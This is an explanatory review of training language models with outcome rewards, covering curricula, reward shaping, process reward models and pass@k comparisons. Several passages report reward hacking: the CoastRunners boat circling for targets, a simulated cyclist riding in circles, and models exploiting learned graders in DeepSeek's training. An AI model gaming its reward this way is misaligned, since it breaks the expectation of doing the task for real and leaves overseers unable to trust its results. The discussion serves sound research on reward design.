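Since a guess is right half the time, the models trained only on the hardest problems had learned essentially nothing. The zero-gradient problem doesn't explain this failure, because with eight guesses per question, about 99% of groups would contain both successes and failures. But the models trained on chains of up to nine equations did well on a length that was not in their training data.

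To check whether the benefit came from variety rather than easiness, the researchers also compared two mixtures, each with three levels of difficulty. A mixture of easy, medium and hard problems brought the Qwen model to 96.8%, while a mixture of three hard levels left it at 52.9%. Training only on very easy problems also failed.

A second experiment used a much smaller model that had already learned from worked solutions with up to about ten operations. After outcome-reward training on 20-operation problems alone, its pass@128 on them was 43%, compared with 85% after training on a mixture of problems with 10 to 20 operations. Ran-Milo and colleagues say that training without simple examples fails entirely, which fits the equation task better than this experiment.

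The theorems apply to a one-layer transformer with a simplified, linear form of attention (the operation that lets a model draw on earlier tokens). The model starts with a slight preference for stepping forward, and training adjusts only part of it, using exact gradients instead of estimates from samples. The positive theorem also excludes examples of medium difficulty, although Ran-Milo and colleagues think a better proof could drop this condition. The main results held in small experiments without most of these simplifications. Still, outcome reward in this theory amplifies a tendency the model already had, and the theory doesn't explain where that tendency comes from.

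### When success rewards the wrong steps

A more general condition covers the chain task. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* defines the *task-advantage ratio* of an operation at a given step as the model's success rate when it chooses that operation divided by its success rate when it chooses something else. This is q1/q0 in the notation used here, so training favours the operation when the ratio is above 1.

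If the ratio for the correct operation is at least 1 + α at every step, for some positive α, the number of updates the model needs grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. This condition would hold, for instance, if each mistake multiplied the chance of success by 0.8, because the ratio would then be at least 1.25 however long the problem was.

That theorem is less encouraging about finding a first success than it sounds, because it counts only updates, while the training procedure it describes keeps drawing attempts until one succeeds. If the model starts out choosing correctly half the time and each mistake multiplies the chance of success by 0.8, an attempt with S steps succeeds with probability 0.9^S. That is one attempt in 8 with 20 steps, and one in 1.4 billion with 200 steps. Correct steps have a clear advantage in both cases, but almost no attempt at the longer problem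 would reveal it.

The opposite problem occurs when success is common but gives little information about which steps were correct. Suppose an input consists of 20 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of a secret subset of them. The model decides whether to include each number. Any wrong subset gives the right answer half the time, so a correct decision about one number helps only if the other 19 decisions are also correct. If the model decides at random, a right answer is only 1 + 1/2^19, or about 1.000002, times as likely after a correct decision as after a wrong one. Learning therefore takes exponentially long, even though the model is rewarded about half the time. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, who carried out the analysis, think that most reasoning problems are easier than this, because a mistake usually lowers the chance of a correct answer.

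The ratio can also fall below 1 when the base model is poor, as in the two-step problem described earlier, where two wrong choices still earn the reward half the time. The ratio there is 2p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of a correct choice. At p = 0.3 it is 0.86, so training makes the correct choice rarer. This lowers the ratio further, to 0.5 when p reaches 0.2. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri prove that a model starting with p below 1/3 ends with a success rate of 1/2, while one starting above 1/3 reaches 1.

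Their result assumes an unlimited number of attempts per update, so noise doesn't cause the failure and more sampling wouldn't fix it. A better starting policy or an easier version of the task would. For example, if some attempts began with the first step already done correctly, the right second step would earn 1 and the wrong one 0, so training wouldn't teach the model the wrong pair.

### Montezuma's Revenge

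Researchers faced the problem of finding a first success long before they trained language models with outcome reward. Their standard example was the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The player scores no points until reaching a key, which requires climbing down ladders, using a rope, jumping over an enemy and climbing up again, and one mistake can be fatal. According to Salimans and Chen, random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that DQN, DeepMind's system for Atari games, still scored 0 after 200 million frames.

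One response was to give the agent extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, reported that the best average score from such methods was around 11,500 points and suggested two reasons why they stalled. An agent may leave a promising area half explored and later have no incentive to return, because the route there is no longer new. It may also fail to get back because it keeps trying random actions on the way. If a route takes 200 precise actions and each has a 1% chance of going wrong, the agent completes it about 13% of the time.

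The Go-Explore algorithm keeps an archive of the situations it has reached and how it reached them. It picks one, returns to it without any random actions, explores from there, and adds any new situations it finds. It distinguishes situations by shrinking the screen to a grey image of 11 by 8 pixels with a few levels of brightness. After this search finds high-scoring routes, a second phase trains a neural network to imitate them reliably when the game includes some randomness.

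Go-Explore averaged 43,763 points on Montezuma's Revenge without game-specific knowledge. The average rose to 666,474 when its archive of visited states instead recorded the player's position, room, level and keys held. On Pitfall, an even harder game, a version with game-specific knowledge averaged 59,494. No earlier algorithm had scored above zero on Pitfall under comparable conditions.

Nobody showed Go-Explore a solution or scored the steps towards one. But it needed a way to return to earlier situations, and the easiest was to restore a saved state of the game. Salimans and Chen also restored saved states, but took them from a human demonstration that scored 71,500 points. Their agent started near the end of the demonstration, and they moved its starting point earlier whenever at least 20% of attempts matched the human's score from there. It eventually played the whole game and scored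 74,500 points.

A language model can easily return to an earlier point in a proof, but it is much harder to decide which of a million partial proofs are different enough to be worth keeping. Go-Explore groups similar Atari game states by comparing small greyscale images of the screen, and that method won't work for proofs.

### Training from zero reward

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested what helps a language model that never succeeds at its task. The model was given a list of the links in a star-shaped network with ten branches of ten points each, and had to write the path from the centre to a given tip. Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters never managed it.

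Four training methods failed completely. The first was a version of GRPO, which had no successful attempts to learn from. VinePPO, which scores a step by how often the model succeeds when it continues from there, also failed. Every continuation failed, so every step had a value of zero. The better credit assignment described in the previous section only distributes credit for a success among the steps of an attempt, so it can't help when every attempt fails.

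The third method scores each step by how often a more capable model can finish the task from there. Prakash and Buvanesh tried two such helpers, which already solved the task about 65% and 85% of the time. Many steps received non-zero scores, but the small model being trained drifted into repeating characters or words. The researchers suspect that the helpers' way of solving the problem was too different from anything the small model would do. The fourth method, which rewards at least one success in several attempts, became unstable because it gives very large weights to failures when nearly every attempt fails. All four methods worked on an easier network with three short branches, where the model initially succeeded about 20% of the time.

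When half of the training problems were easier networks with five branches of five points, the model began to solve the larger ones too, without any change to the algorithm. One of the helper models had trained only on the five-by-five networks and still solved about 65% of the ten-by-ten ones.

Some easy problems were useless, however. With two branches of five points, the model learned to try two branches and then commit to an answer. With five branches of two points, it learned to look up the answer in the list, without going back from a dead end. Neither habit works on the large network. But when the researchers mixed these problems with the five-by-five and ten-by-ten networks, the model learned to solve them all. So they didn't have to know in advance which easy problems would help, as long as the mixture included some that did.

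In a blog version of the study, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) report that first training the model on a stronger model's successful solutions also helped. They caution that they studied one kind of puzzle, and the paper's experiments used only one base model. The approach also requires the model to solve some easier problems from the start.

The mixture also doesn't have to be ordered from easy to hard. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified transformer that can already carry out single operations and has to learn to chain them. When the model trains only on problems beyond a certain length, the gradient is close to zero. In a mixture, the model learns the shortest problems first, which makes slightly longer ones learnable, and so on. Progress is steady if each length is only a modest multiple of the one before,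 but if the gaps are large, training stalls for long periods between jumps. Experiments with multiplying numbers of different lengths showed the same pattern, and some runs with large gaps never got past the plateau.

### Is an easy-to-hard curriculum guidance?

If a model solves a hard task only after practising on easier ones, porby would say that outcome reward didn't do it alone, because porby counts any structure that leads the learner towards success as guidance. Choosing the easier tasks can require a lot of insight into the solution. For example, someone who knows that the star puzzle calls for going back from dead ends can see why two-point branches won't teach it, and in the case of the lock, the curriculum contains the solution.

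The counterargument is that nobody scored individual steps or told the model how to solve anything. The easy problems also had only an outcome reward, and the model worked out for itself how to follow a branch and return. A person doesn't always have to choose the tasks, either. In *Frontier Learning* (Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2026), a program sets the difficulty of automatically generated puzzles. It scores each problem that the model solves at least once as 1 minus the success rate, and gives 0 to problems that the model never solves. With 16 attempts, one success gives 0.94, eight give 0.5, and 16 give 0. The program then favours settings with high scores and tries small variations on them. On a task called DICE, this method reached 71.8 in a long run, compared with 33.3 for the baseline. The program built the curriculum entirely from outcomes, much as self-play gave AlphaZero opponents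 of the right strength. People had still written the puzzle generator and decided which of its settings could vary.

If "alone" only rules out rewards for intermediate steps, training with a curriculum still counts as outcome reward alone. If it rules out all outside help, a curriculum doesn't qualify, but some curricula give much more help than others. One reasonable measure of that help is how much the curriculum's designer has to know. Starting a learner near the end of Montezuma's Revenge requires a recording of someone playing the game well, while a designer can make a smaller star network without knowing how to search one. Training on easier problems could therefore help with problems nobody has solved, provided the same methods work on both. Mathematicians can't start a model one step from the end of an unknown proof, but they can give it simpler theorems in the same field, though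 the methods it learns there may not be the ones it needs.

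## Must reward be shaped towards the intended solution?

Easier practice problems can help a learner that hardly ever succeeds. So can reward shaping, which adds rewards for progress on the hard problem itself. These extra rewards can speed up learning a great deal, but a learner may find a way to collect them without finishing the task. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which extra rewards avoid this problem.

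### The cyclist who rides in circles

Suppose a simulated cyclist earns 100 for reaching a goal 50 metres away. A beginner would rarely get there by chance, so the designer adds 1 for every metre towards the goal and nothing for moving away. Riding straight there earns 150. But one lap of a small circle takes the cyclist 10 metres closer and then 10 metres back, which earns 10. Fifteen laps earn as much as reaching the goal, and the cyclist can keep circling. Ng and his colleagues cited a real case in which an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle circled near its starting point.

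The designer can fix this by subtracting 1 for every metre the agent moves in the wrong direction. A lap then earns 10 − 10 = 0, and every route to the goal earns 50 on the way, however long it is.

The general rule uses a *potential*, Φ, which is any function that gives each state a number for how promising it looks. For a move from state s to state s', the designer adds the bonus

γΦ(s') − Φ(s),

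where γ is the discount factor, the number (at most 1) that multiplies a reward for each step of delay. In the cyclist's case, Φ is minus the distance to the goal and γ is 1. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding such a bonus never changes which policy is best. To see why, add up the discounted bonuses over an attempt of T steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

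In the sum, every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If final states have a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The learner's actions can't affect this term, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount. The γ matters when later rewards are discounted. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the shaping rewards, without the γ, are +1 for a metre forward and −1 for a metre back. The cyclist could then still gain 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 by riding a metre forward and back.

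They also proved a converse. If a bonus does not have this form, there is some environment in which it changes the best policy.

The shaped reward for the square-root equation fails the test because it gave the learner 0.2 for reaching the fourth-degree equation and let the learner keep it. The designer could give it the safe form by subtracting the 0.2 at the end of any attempt that received it. The careful, lucky and short solutions would then each get a total reward of 1, and the careless one 0, as under outcome reward.

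A bonus that cancels out can still help because it arrives before the outcome reward. The ideal potential is the true chance of success from each state. Each bonus would then equal the change in that chance from the last step, so the learner would only need to look one step ahead.

Bonuses that are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged don't help GRPO, which scores each attempt only by its total reward. All the attempts in a group start from the same question, so these bonuses would add the same constant to each total, and subtracting the group's mean would remove it. A bonus can affect GRPO's updates only by changing the differences between totals, and then the theorem no longer guarantees that the best policy stays the same.

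### A score in place of the goal

In 2016 OpenAI published an example of what can happen without that protection. It had trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, using the game's score as the reward. Human players try to finish the race ahead of the other boats, but the score comes from hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and drove the wrong way, yet it scored about 20% more on average than human players.

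The targets worked like the cyclist's bonus when there was no penalty for turning back. If the reward had depended only on finishing position, the boat would have gained nothing by staying in the lagoon, but a boat steering at random might have gone a long time without any reward.

### A hand-made reward for Dota 2

Shaping without a guarantee can also work very well. In April 2019 OpenAI Five, a system trained with a heavily shaped reward, beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes fight to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 20,000 steps, compared with about 80 moves in chess, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019).

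Each hero received a reward of 5 for winning. Heroes also received 0.006 for each unit of gold gained, 2.25 to 4.5 for destroying an enemy tower and 6 for destroying a barracks, and a hero lost 1 for dying. Team members wrote this list at the start of the project, using their knowledge of the game, and changed it little afterwards. Some entries make sense only as corrections to others. For example, a hero lost 0.6 for killing an enemy hero, because the gold and experience from the kill already brought such a large reward.

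Another adjustment dealt with credit among teammates. If ρ is what a hero earned and ρ̄ is the average for its team, the hero received

(1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄.

The researchers ultimately wanted τ = 1, where teammates share all rewards equally, but they found that a lower value early in training gave each hero a clearer signal about its own play.

Berner and colleagues modelled the reward loosely on potential-based shaping and acknowledge that that method's guarantees don't apply. A team kept its bonuses at the end of the game, so a losing team could in principle have earned more than a winning one. At the start of a game, before other adjustments, gaining about 830 gold earned a hero as much reward as winning. Competition probably limited the damage, because the opposing team's average reward was subtracted from each hero's. The two teams therefore could not both profit from gathering gold, and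 a team that neglected its base would soon lose it.

They also tried a small run that rewarded only winning or losing. On their rating scale, random play scores 0, a hand-written program about 100, and the version that beat the champions 254. The outcome-only agent reached 155, which surprised them, but it needed far more games than an agent with the shaped reward. It played less well early in a game but had learned to coordinate fights later on.

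Berner and colleagues also changed how far ahead the outcome-only agent valued rewards, from three minutes to an hour, so the reward wasn't the only difference between the runs. Self-play probably made the result possible, since every game has a winning team and the learner never faces an endless run of failures. Shaping clearly saved time in Dota 2, but we don't know how good the outcome-only agent would have become with ten months of training.

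### Why DeepSeek did not score the steps

Progress in an argument is harder for a program to measure than gold or towers, so developers usually measure it with a *process reward model*, a neural network trained to score the steps of a solution. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek tried this and abandoned it for three reasons.

DeepSeek found that process reward models, which grade each step of a solution, were good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but that in large-scale training the benefit didn't justify the extra computation. It described three problems. First, nobody has a good general definition of a step. (Squaring both sides of an equation twice could be one step or two.) Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, a model in training will exploit any learned grader of this kind, and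 retraining the grader takes computing power and complicates the rest of training. DeepSeek added that its failures don't prove the approach can't work.

Of the three reasons, only the third also applies to grading whole responses. When DeepSeek trained R1, the assistant that followed R1-Zero, it used learned graders of whole responses for questions without checkable answers. It used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use led to reward hacking. Reward hacking seems to be a problem with learned graders in general, and it affects process reward more because programs can check so few intermediate steps.

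### What step rewards could save in theory

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) examines how much perfectly accurate step rewards would help a learner that works from a fixed collection of past attempts. It compares a collection that includes the reward for every step with one that includes only the total reward for each attempt.

Comparing attempts that pass through the same situation can separate the parts of their totals, even though totals look much less informative because an error of +0.3 on one step and −0.3 on another would cancel. Suppose every attempt passes through one midpoint, with two ways to reach it, A and B, and two ways to continue, C and D. A then C earns 0.5, A then D earns 0.7, and B then C earns 0.2. Replacing C with D after A adds 0.2, so B then D must earn 0.4, even if nobody has tried it.

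Their method fits step rewards whose sums match the observed totals as closely as possible, then passes them to an ordinary algorithm. To keep the resulting loss of reward below ε, it needs a number of attempts proportional to at most

H³ × C × log N / ε²,

where H is the number of steps and N is the number of candidate reward functions, one of which must be the true one. C measures *coverage*. It is the largest factor by which any policy under consideration takes an action in some situation more often than the policy that produced the data did.

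Suppose a journey has 20 junctions with two roads at each. Travellers who choose at random take each road half the time, so C is only 2, even though any particular complete route turns up about once in a million journeys. Jia and colleagues proved that the number of attempts needed to learn from outcome rewards depends on C rather than on how rare a complete route is. Learning from step rewards also takes at least C/ε² attempts in the worst case, so outcome rewards are no harder to learn from, apart from factors that depend on H.

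Those factors can be large. H³ is a million for an attempt of 100 steps, although a better analysis might reduce it. The result is also weaker for language models, because the situation is the whole text so far and two different derivations never arrive at the same midpoint. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their measure then becomes coverage of complete attempts. Apart from those factors, the theorem still implies that learning from outcome data and learning from step data require similar amounts of data, but both amounts could be enormous.

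The comparison is also between the total reward and the step rewards that add up to it. When only the final answer to a maths problem is rewarded, every step reward except the last is 0, so listing the step rewards separately adds no information. People who label steps as correct or promising add information that this comparison leaves out.

#### When the total hides the parts

Chen and colleagues studied a learner that collects its own attempts. Their bound for outcome reward grows with coverability and the cube of the attempt's length, but they also constructed a two-step problem where outcome reward is exponentially worse.

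The bound assumes that the learner's candidate functions include good approximations to the true rewards and values, and that the set of candidates is rich enough to remain adequate after a step of planning backwards. Chen and colleagues drop the second assumption when each action has only one possible effect, as when adding a token to a text. Under these conditions, the bound is within a factor of about H of a comparable bound for step rewards.

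A simplified example shows how outcome reward can still fail. A learner sets 20 switches at once. The first step gives a reward of 1 for each switch in the right position, and the second gives 1 for each switch in the wrong position, plus 20 if all of them are right. A learner that sees both rewards can change one switch at a time and find the right setting in about 20 tries. But if it sees only the total, it gets 20 for every wrong setting and 40 for the right one, so it has to guess, which takes about half a million tries on average.

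This is consistent with the positive results, because their bounds account for poor coverage. The switches have about a million settings, and random data includes the right one about once in a million attempts, so C is about a million. Under the bounds, a learner could need that many attempts. Step rewards avoid the need for so many because each switch contributes separately to the first reward, a pattern that disappears in the total. In the problem that Chen and colleagues constructed, the step rewards also have a simple mathematical structure that their sum lacks.

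So a learner with good coverage can recover what it needs from total rewards with moderately more data, but one that depends on a special pattern in the step rewards may not. The switches are contrived, and I know of no reason to expect the parts of ordinary mathematical reasoning to cancel out so exactly.

#### Making step rewards from outcomes

Developers can also turn outcomes into step rewards by counting how often a model succeeds when it continues from each point, as VinePPO does to estimate advantages. Jia and colleagues proved that if the reward for each step is the *change* in this success rate, the best policy remains the best, whichever model supplies the continuations. This result closely resembles the shaping theorem, with the success rate as the potential.

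Rewarding each step with the success rate after it, instead of the change in that rate, can favour the worse option. Suppose that after option A, the model continuing the attempt succeeds half the time, but a better second step would guarantee success. After option B, it succeeds 90% of the time whatever the second step is. The success rates after the two steps add up to 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 for A with the better second step and 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 for B, so training would favour B. If the starting rate is 0.4, for example, the changes add up to 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 for A and 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 for B, so training would correctly favour A.

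The guarantee weakens as the estimates get worse, especially for longer attempts. DeepSeek tried to guide a search with predicted values and described training a fine-grained value model as inherently difficult.

### Experiments with step rewards

In the 2022 study by Uesato and colleagues, training on final answers matched the accuracy of step-by-step supervision, but more of the correct answers came from faulty reasoning. The best systems, which used learned graders, reduced that share to 3.4%.

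For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people label about 800,000 steps in solutions to competition problems. They compared a grader trained on such labels with one trained on final answers. When choosing the best of many solutions, the step-trained grader picked a correct one 78% of the time and the other 72%. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) counts this as an improvement of about 8% and estimates that matching it without the better grader would take roughly eight times the training compute.

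But neither grader was used to train the model that wrote the solutions. The result therefore supports DeepSeek's view that process reward models are good at ranking answers, but doesn't test its objection to training a model against them.

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) used step rewards in training. They trained a half-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems with five different rewards, keeping the algorithm and settings the same. Their process reward was the share of steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions much longer than the reference. They measured accuracy on 1,319 test problems and the quality of the reasoning on 45 of them.

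| Reward | Accuracy | Valid reasoning | Average difference in length from the reference, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% | 56% | 3.0 |
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% | 6.5 |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% | 3.5 |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.4% | not given | not given |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3% | not given | not given |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% | 3.6 |

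Process reward produced the most accurate model, ten points ahead of outcome reward. According to the paper's abstract, it also led to more valid reasoning and solution lengths closer to the reference, but the paper's measurements show the opposite. The process-only model wrote long solutions that often contradicted themselves. A smaller share of its steps matched the reference than in the outcome-only model (64% against 77%), even though it was rewarded for matching them.

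The ten-point gap is too large to come from the choice of test problems, but Palandye and colleagues ran each condition only once, so they don't know how much the results vary between runs. Adding a little process reward to outcome reward apparently lowered accuracy by more than four points. They suspect that the two signals conflicted, but the drop could also be due to chance.

The process reward also contained some information about the outcome, because the last calculation in a reference solution normally gives the answer. And it favoured the method used in the reference solution. Suppose a problem asks for the perimeter of a 20-by-15-foot rectangle, and the reference solution doubles each side and adds the results, getting 40, 30 and 70. A student who adds the sides first and then doubles the sum gets 35 and 70. Both methods are correct, but only one of the student's two steps matches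 the reference.

### Graders that learn about steps from outcomes

People may not need to label the steps. Uesato and colleagues had already seen hints that a grader trained only on final answers can learn to judge steps. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) found a much stronger effect in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*.

A language model received a problem and somebody else's solution. It wrote out its reasoning, labelled each step of the solution as valid or invalid, and then judged whether the whole solution was correct. Its reward was 1 if that final verdict was right and 0 otherwise, regardless of the step labels.

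ProcessBench tests whether a grader can find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there isn't one. After training on only 3,200 solutions, a model with 4 billion parameters improved from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. A 7-billion-parameter grader trained on human step labels scored 56.5, but it was an older model, so the comparison isn't entirely fair to human labels.

The written reasoning appears essential. A related 4-billion-parameter model gained 13.9 points when it reasoned first but only 0.7 when it had to give the labels immediately. If checking the steps helps a grader reach the right verdict, outcome reward strengthens the checking, as it does any other useful step.

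Fan and colleagues also derived a lower limit on what the reasoning must reveal:

information about the steps ≥ U − E − L.

U is the uncertainty about the verdict before the model starts to reason, E is an allowance for the mistakes the trained model still makes, and L is the uncertainty about the verdict that would remain even if the valid steps were known. For example, if two verdicts are equally likely at the start (U = 1 bit), the trained model is wrong 10% of the time (E = 0.47), and knowing which steps are valid determines the verdict (L = 0), the reasoning must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the steps.

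Reasoning could satisfy the inequality without locating the mistake. For example, reasoning that said only "there is a mistake somewhere" would contain information about the steps, which could be enough. The evidence that the model learned to locate mistakes comes from ProcessBench.

The inequality is more useful for predicting when the method should fail. If a grader can guess the verdict from some superficial feature of the solution, U is small and checking the steps is unnecessary. If training doesn't make the verdicts more accurate, E stays large. If the validity of the steps doesn't settle the outcome, L is large. Fan and colleagues add a fourth condition, that a weak model may be unable to write a sound check even when it needs one.

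Their experiments support at least two of these predictions. An agent that uses tools can take only valid steps and still fail because it stops too early or never looks for the right evidence. On a test of such tasks, the average improvements for three models were much smaller, between 2.5 and 5.4 points. An older 7-billion-parameter model kept getting better at verdicts, while its ability to find the first mistake peaked early and then declined. The researchers think it had found a shortcut for recognising wrong solutions.

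Training only raised accuracy at choosing the best of eight answers from 72.8% to 73.3%. All these tests also use solutions that other models had already written. A model trained against such a grader would be rewarded for anything that fooled it, as in Karpathy's story about "dhdhdhdh", so good performance on ProcessBench doesn't show that the grader would be safe to use as a reward.

### The price of a bonus

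The formula for a single step gives the exchange rate between a bonus and the goal. Without shaping, training favours a step when it raises the success rate, that is, when q1 − q0 is positive. If the designer pays a bonus w for the step and never takes it back, the condition becomes

q1 − q0 + w > 0.

A bonus of 0.2 for a step will therefore make that step more common even if it lowers the success rate by up to 20 percentage points. If the fourth-degree route to solving the square-root equation succeeds 85% of the time and the short route 95%, a bonus of 0.2 for the fourth-degree route makes the learner abandon the short route, which is better. By narrowing what a learner finds, shaping makes the result easier to predict, which porby counts as an advantage, but it also rules out good solutions that the designer didn't think of.

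Designers sometimes knowingly accept lower accuracy when they shape the reward. R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language when training R1. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this made the model slightly less accurate but its reasoning easier to read.

A small bonus can do more than small harm under GRPO, which divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all 16 attempts at a hard problem fail, and one of them earns a bonus of 0.2. Its advantage is (0.2 − 0.0125)/0.048, or about 3.9. A single correct answer worth 1 would have the same advantage in a group of 16 without bonuses, and so would a failed attempt with a bonus of only 0.001 if no other attempt earned a reward.

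On the hardest problems, where outcome reward alone would teach nothing, the bonus therefore determines the whole update. If it rewards real progress, the model may eventually reach its first correct answer. If the model has found an easy way to earn the bonus without making progress, training will reinforce that trick at full strength, with no correct answers in the group to offset it.

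## New ability, or old ability made reliable?

When training raises a model's test score, with or without shaping, the model may now solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it may solve on the first try problems it used to solve once in many tries. Amrith Setlur and Aviral Kumar, who work on this kind of training, call the first discovery and the second sharpening. Both can raise a score based on one attempt per problem, so to distinguish them, researchers compare pass@k for the base and trained models as k grows.

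### Curves that cross

If a base model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, it has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Sharpening that raises the success rate to 60% increases pass@1 by 59 points but pass@256 by only 8, and makes almost no difference at k = 1,024. If the base model had solved the problem only once in a billion attempts, reaching 60% would have raised pass@k at every k that is practical to test.

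Sharpening can even leave the trained model behind. Imagine a test with two problems:

| | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| Trained model | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is ahead with up to 17 attempts per problem and behind with 18 or more. Training could make it stop solving problem B because only about 8% of groups of eight attempts would include a success on B, so most updates would come from other problems. Those updates may move probability away from the unusual approach that B needs. A test score of zero could also mean that successes are too rare to observe. If the trained model still solved B once in 2,000 attempts, its pass@256 on that problem would be only 12%.

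### The base model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison on a large scale in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they took five open base models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and compared them to versions that other groups had trained with outcome reward. The six mathematics tests ranged from grade-school word problems to AIME 2024. Both models in a pair got the same prompt, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens. The researchers also compared two pairs of models on programming and one pair on mathematics problems with pictures.

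The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. One trained model known for its AIME results started nearly 30 points ahead of its base and still ended up behind. The programming results followed the same pattern, and luck is unlikely to explain them because a program has to pass a full set of test cases.

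In a separate run on 2,000 competition problems, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while pass@256 steadily fell. Six different training algorithms gave nearly the same results. Drawing 32 attempts per problem instead of 8 helped slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k. The trained model's answers had become less varied, so the researchers also made its sampling more random, to match the base model's. That helped a little too, so lost variety explains only part of the narrowing.

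They then measured how probable the trained model's solutions are under the base model, using *perplexity*, which is lower for more predictable text. For example, a text has a perplexity of 2 if the model gives every token a probability of 0.5. On two AIME problems, the trained model's solutions had perplexities at the lower end of the range for the base model's own solutions. They looked like solutions the base model tends to write, though two problems are a small sample.

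For comparison, Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning that it had learned by imitating R1's solutions. Its curve stayed well above the base model's as k grew, so the test can detect an expansion in what a model solves. But R1 was itself trained partly with outcome reward, so the comparison doesn't show that only imitation can produce such an expansion.

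Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model sets the limit for current RLVR. They leave open whether much more training could move that limit.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

At large k, a model can score well by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random on each attempt would have a pass@1024 of about 64%. Wen and colleagues, who argue that outcome reward favours correct reasoning, propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the model's written reasoning, are correct.

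They applied it to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model and a version trained with outcome reward, and had a smaller language model judge the reasoning. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the trained model now stayed ahead up to k = 1,024. On easier tests the gap was small, because both models solved most problems within a few attempts.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection that the base model was guessing, and read solutions by hand. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 grade-school problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On AIME 2024 the figure was 5 of 6, leaving out one unclear case. So the base model's rare successes were not mostly guesses, but six AIME problems are too few to settle much.

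The automatic judge is imperfect, and the gap could have stayed open because it was too strict about the base model's untidy writing. Leniency can't explain the gap, because more attempts would have given the base model more chances to get a bad solution accepted, and the gap would have closed. CoT-Pass@K weakens the evidence from mathematics, where answers can be guessed, but it doesn't explain why base models also overtook trained ones in programming.

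### Longer training

Another reply is that the models hadn't been trained for long enough. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. On some mathematics tests they saw the same narrowing as Yue and colleagues. On other tasks the trained model stayed ahead of the base model at every k they tried, and it regularly solved some puzzles that the base model never solved. The gains at large k were greatest on the tasks the base model had done worst on.

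Training for that long is difficult. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), another study of prolonged training, reports that programming scores dropped sharply when one run was continued without changes. At other times, progress stalled and the policy suddenly moved far from its *reference policy*, an earlier copy of the model that a penalty is meant to keep it close to. The remedy was to make the current model the new reference, clear the optimiser's stored state and continue training. A short run may therefore level off because of its settings rather than a limit on what a model can learn from reward.

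### A curriculum with a teacher

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, claim gains beyond the base model from a different method. They first had the model attempt every training problem 256 times. They chose between 20 and 43 problems that it solved only after many attempts or not at all, had a stronger model write detailed solutions, and trained the original model to imitate those solutions. They then trained it with ordinary outcome reward on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated this cycle three times for each of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

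Training with the curriculum raised average pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 9.8 points over the base models. Training with outcome reward alone lowered it by 0.5 points. The curriculum-trained models solved 226 of the 538 cases in which a base model had failed all 256 attempts, but failed on 38 problems that the base models had solved.

Cai and colleagues did not test outcome reward alone, because their training also used the teacher's solutions. They report no run that used the solutions without reinforcement learning, so their results can't separate the effect of the solutions from that of the reinforcement learning.

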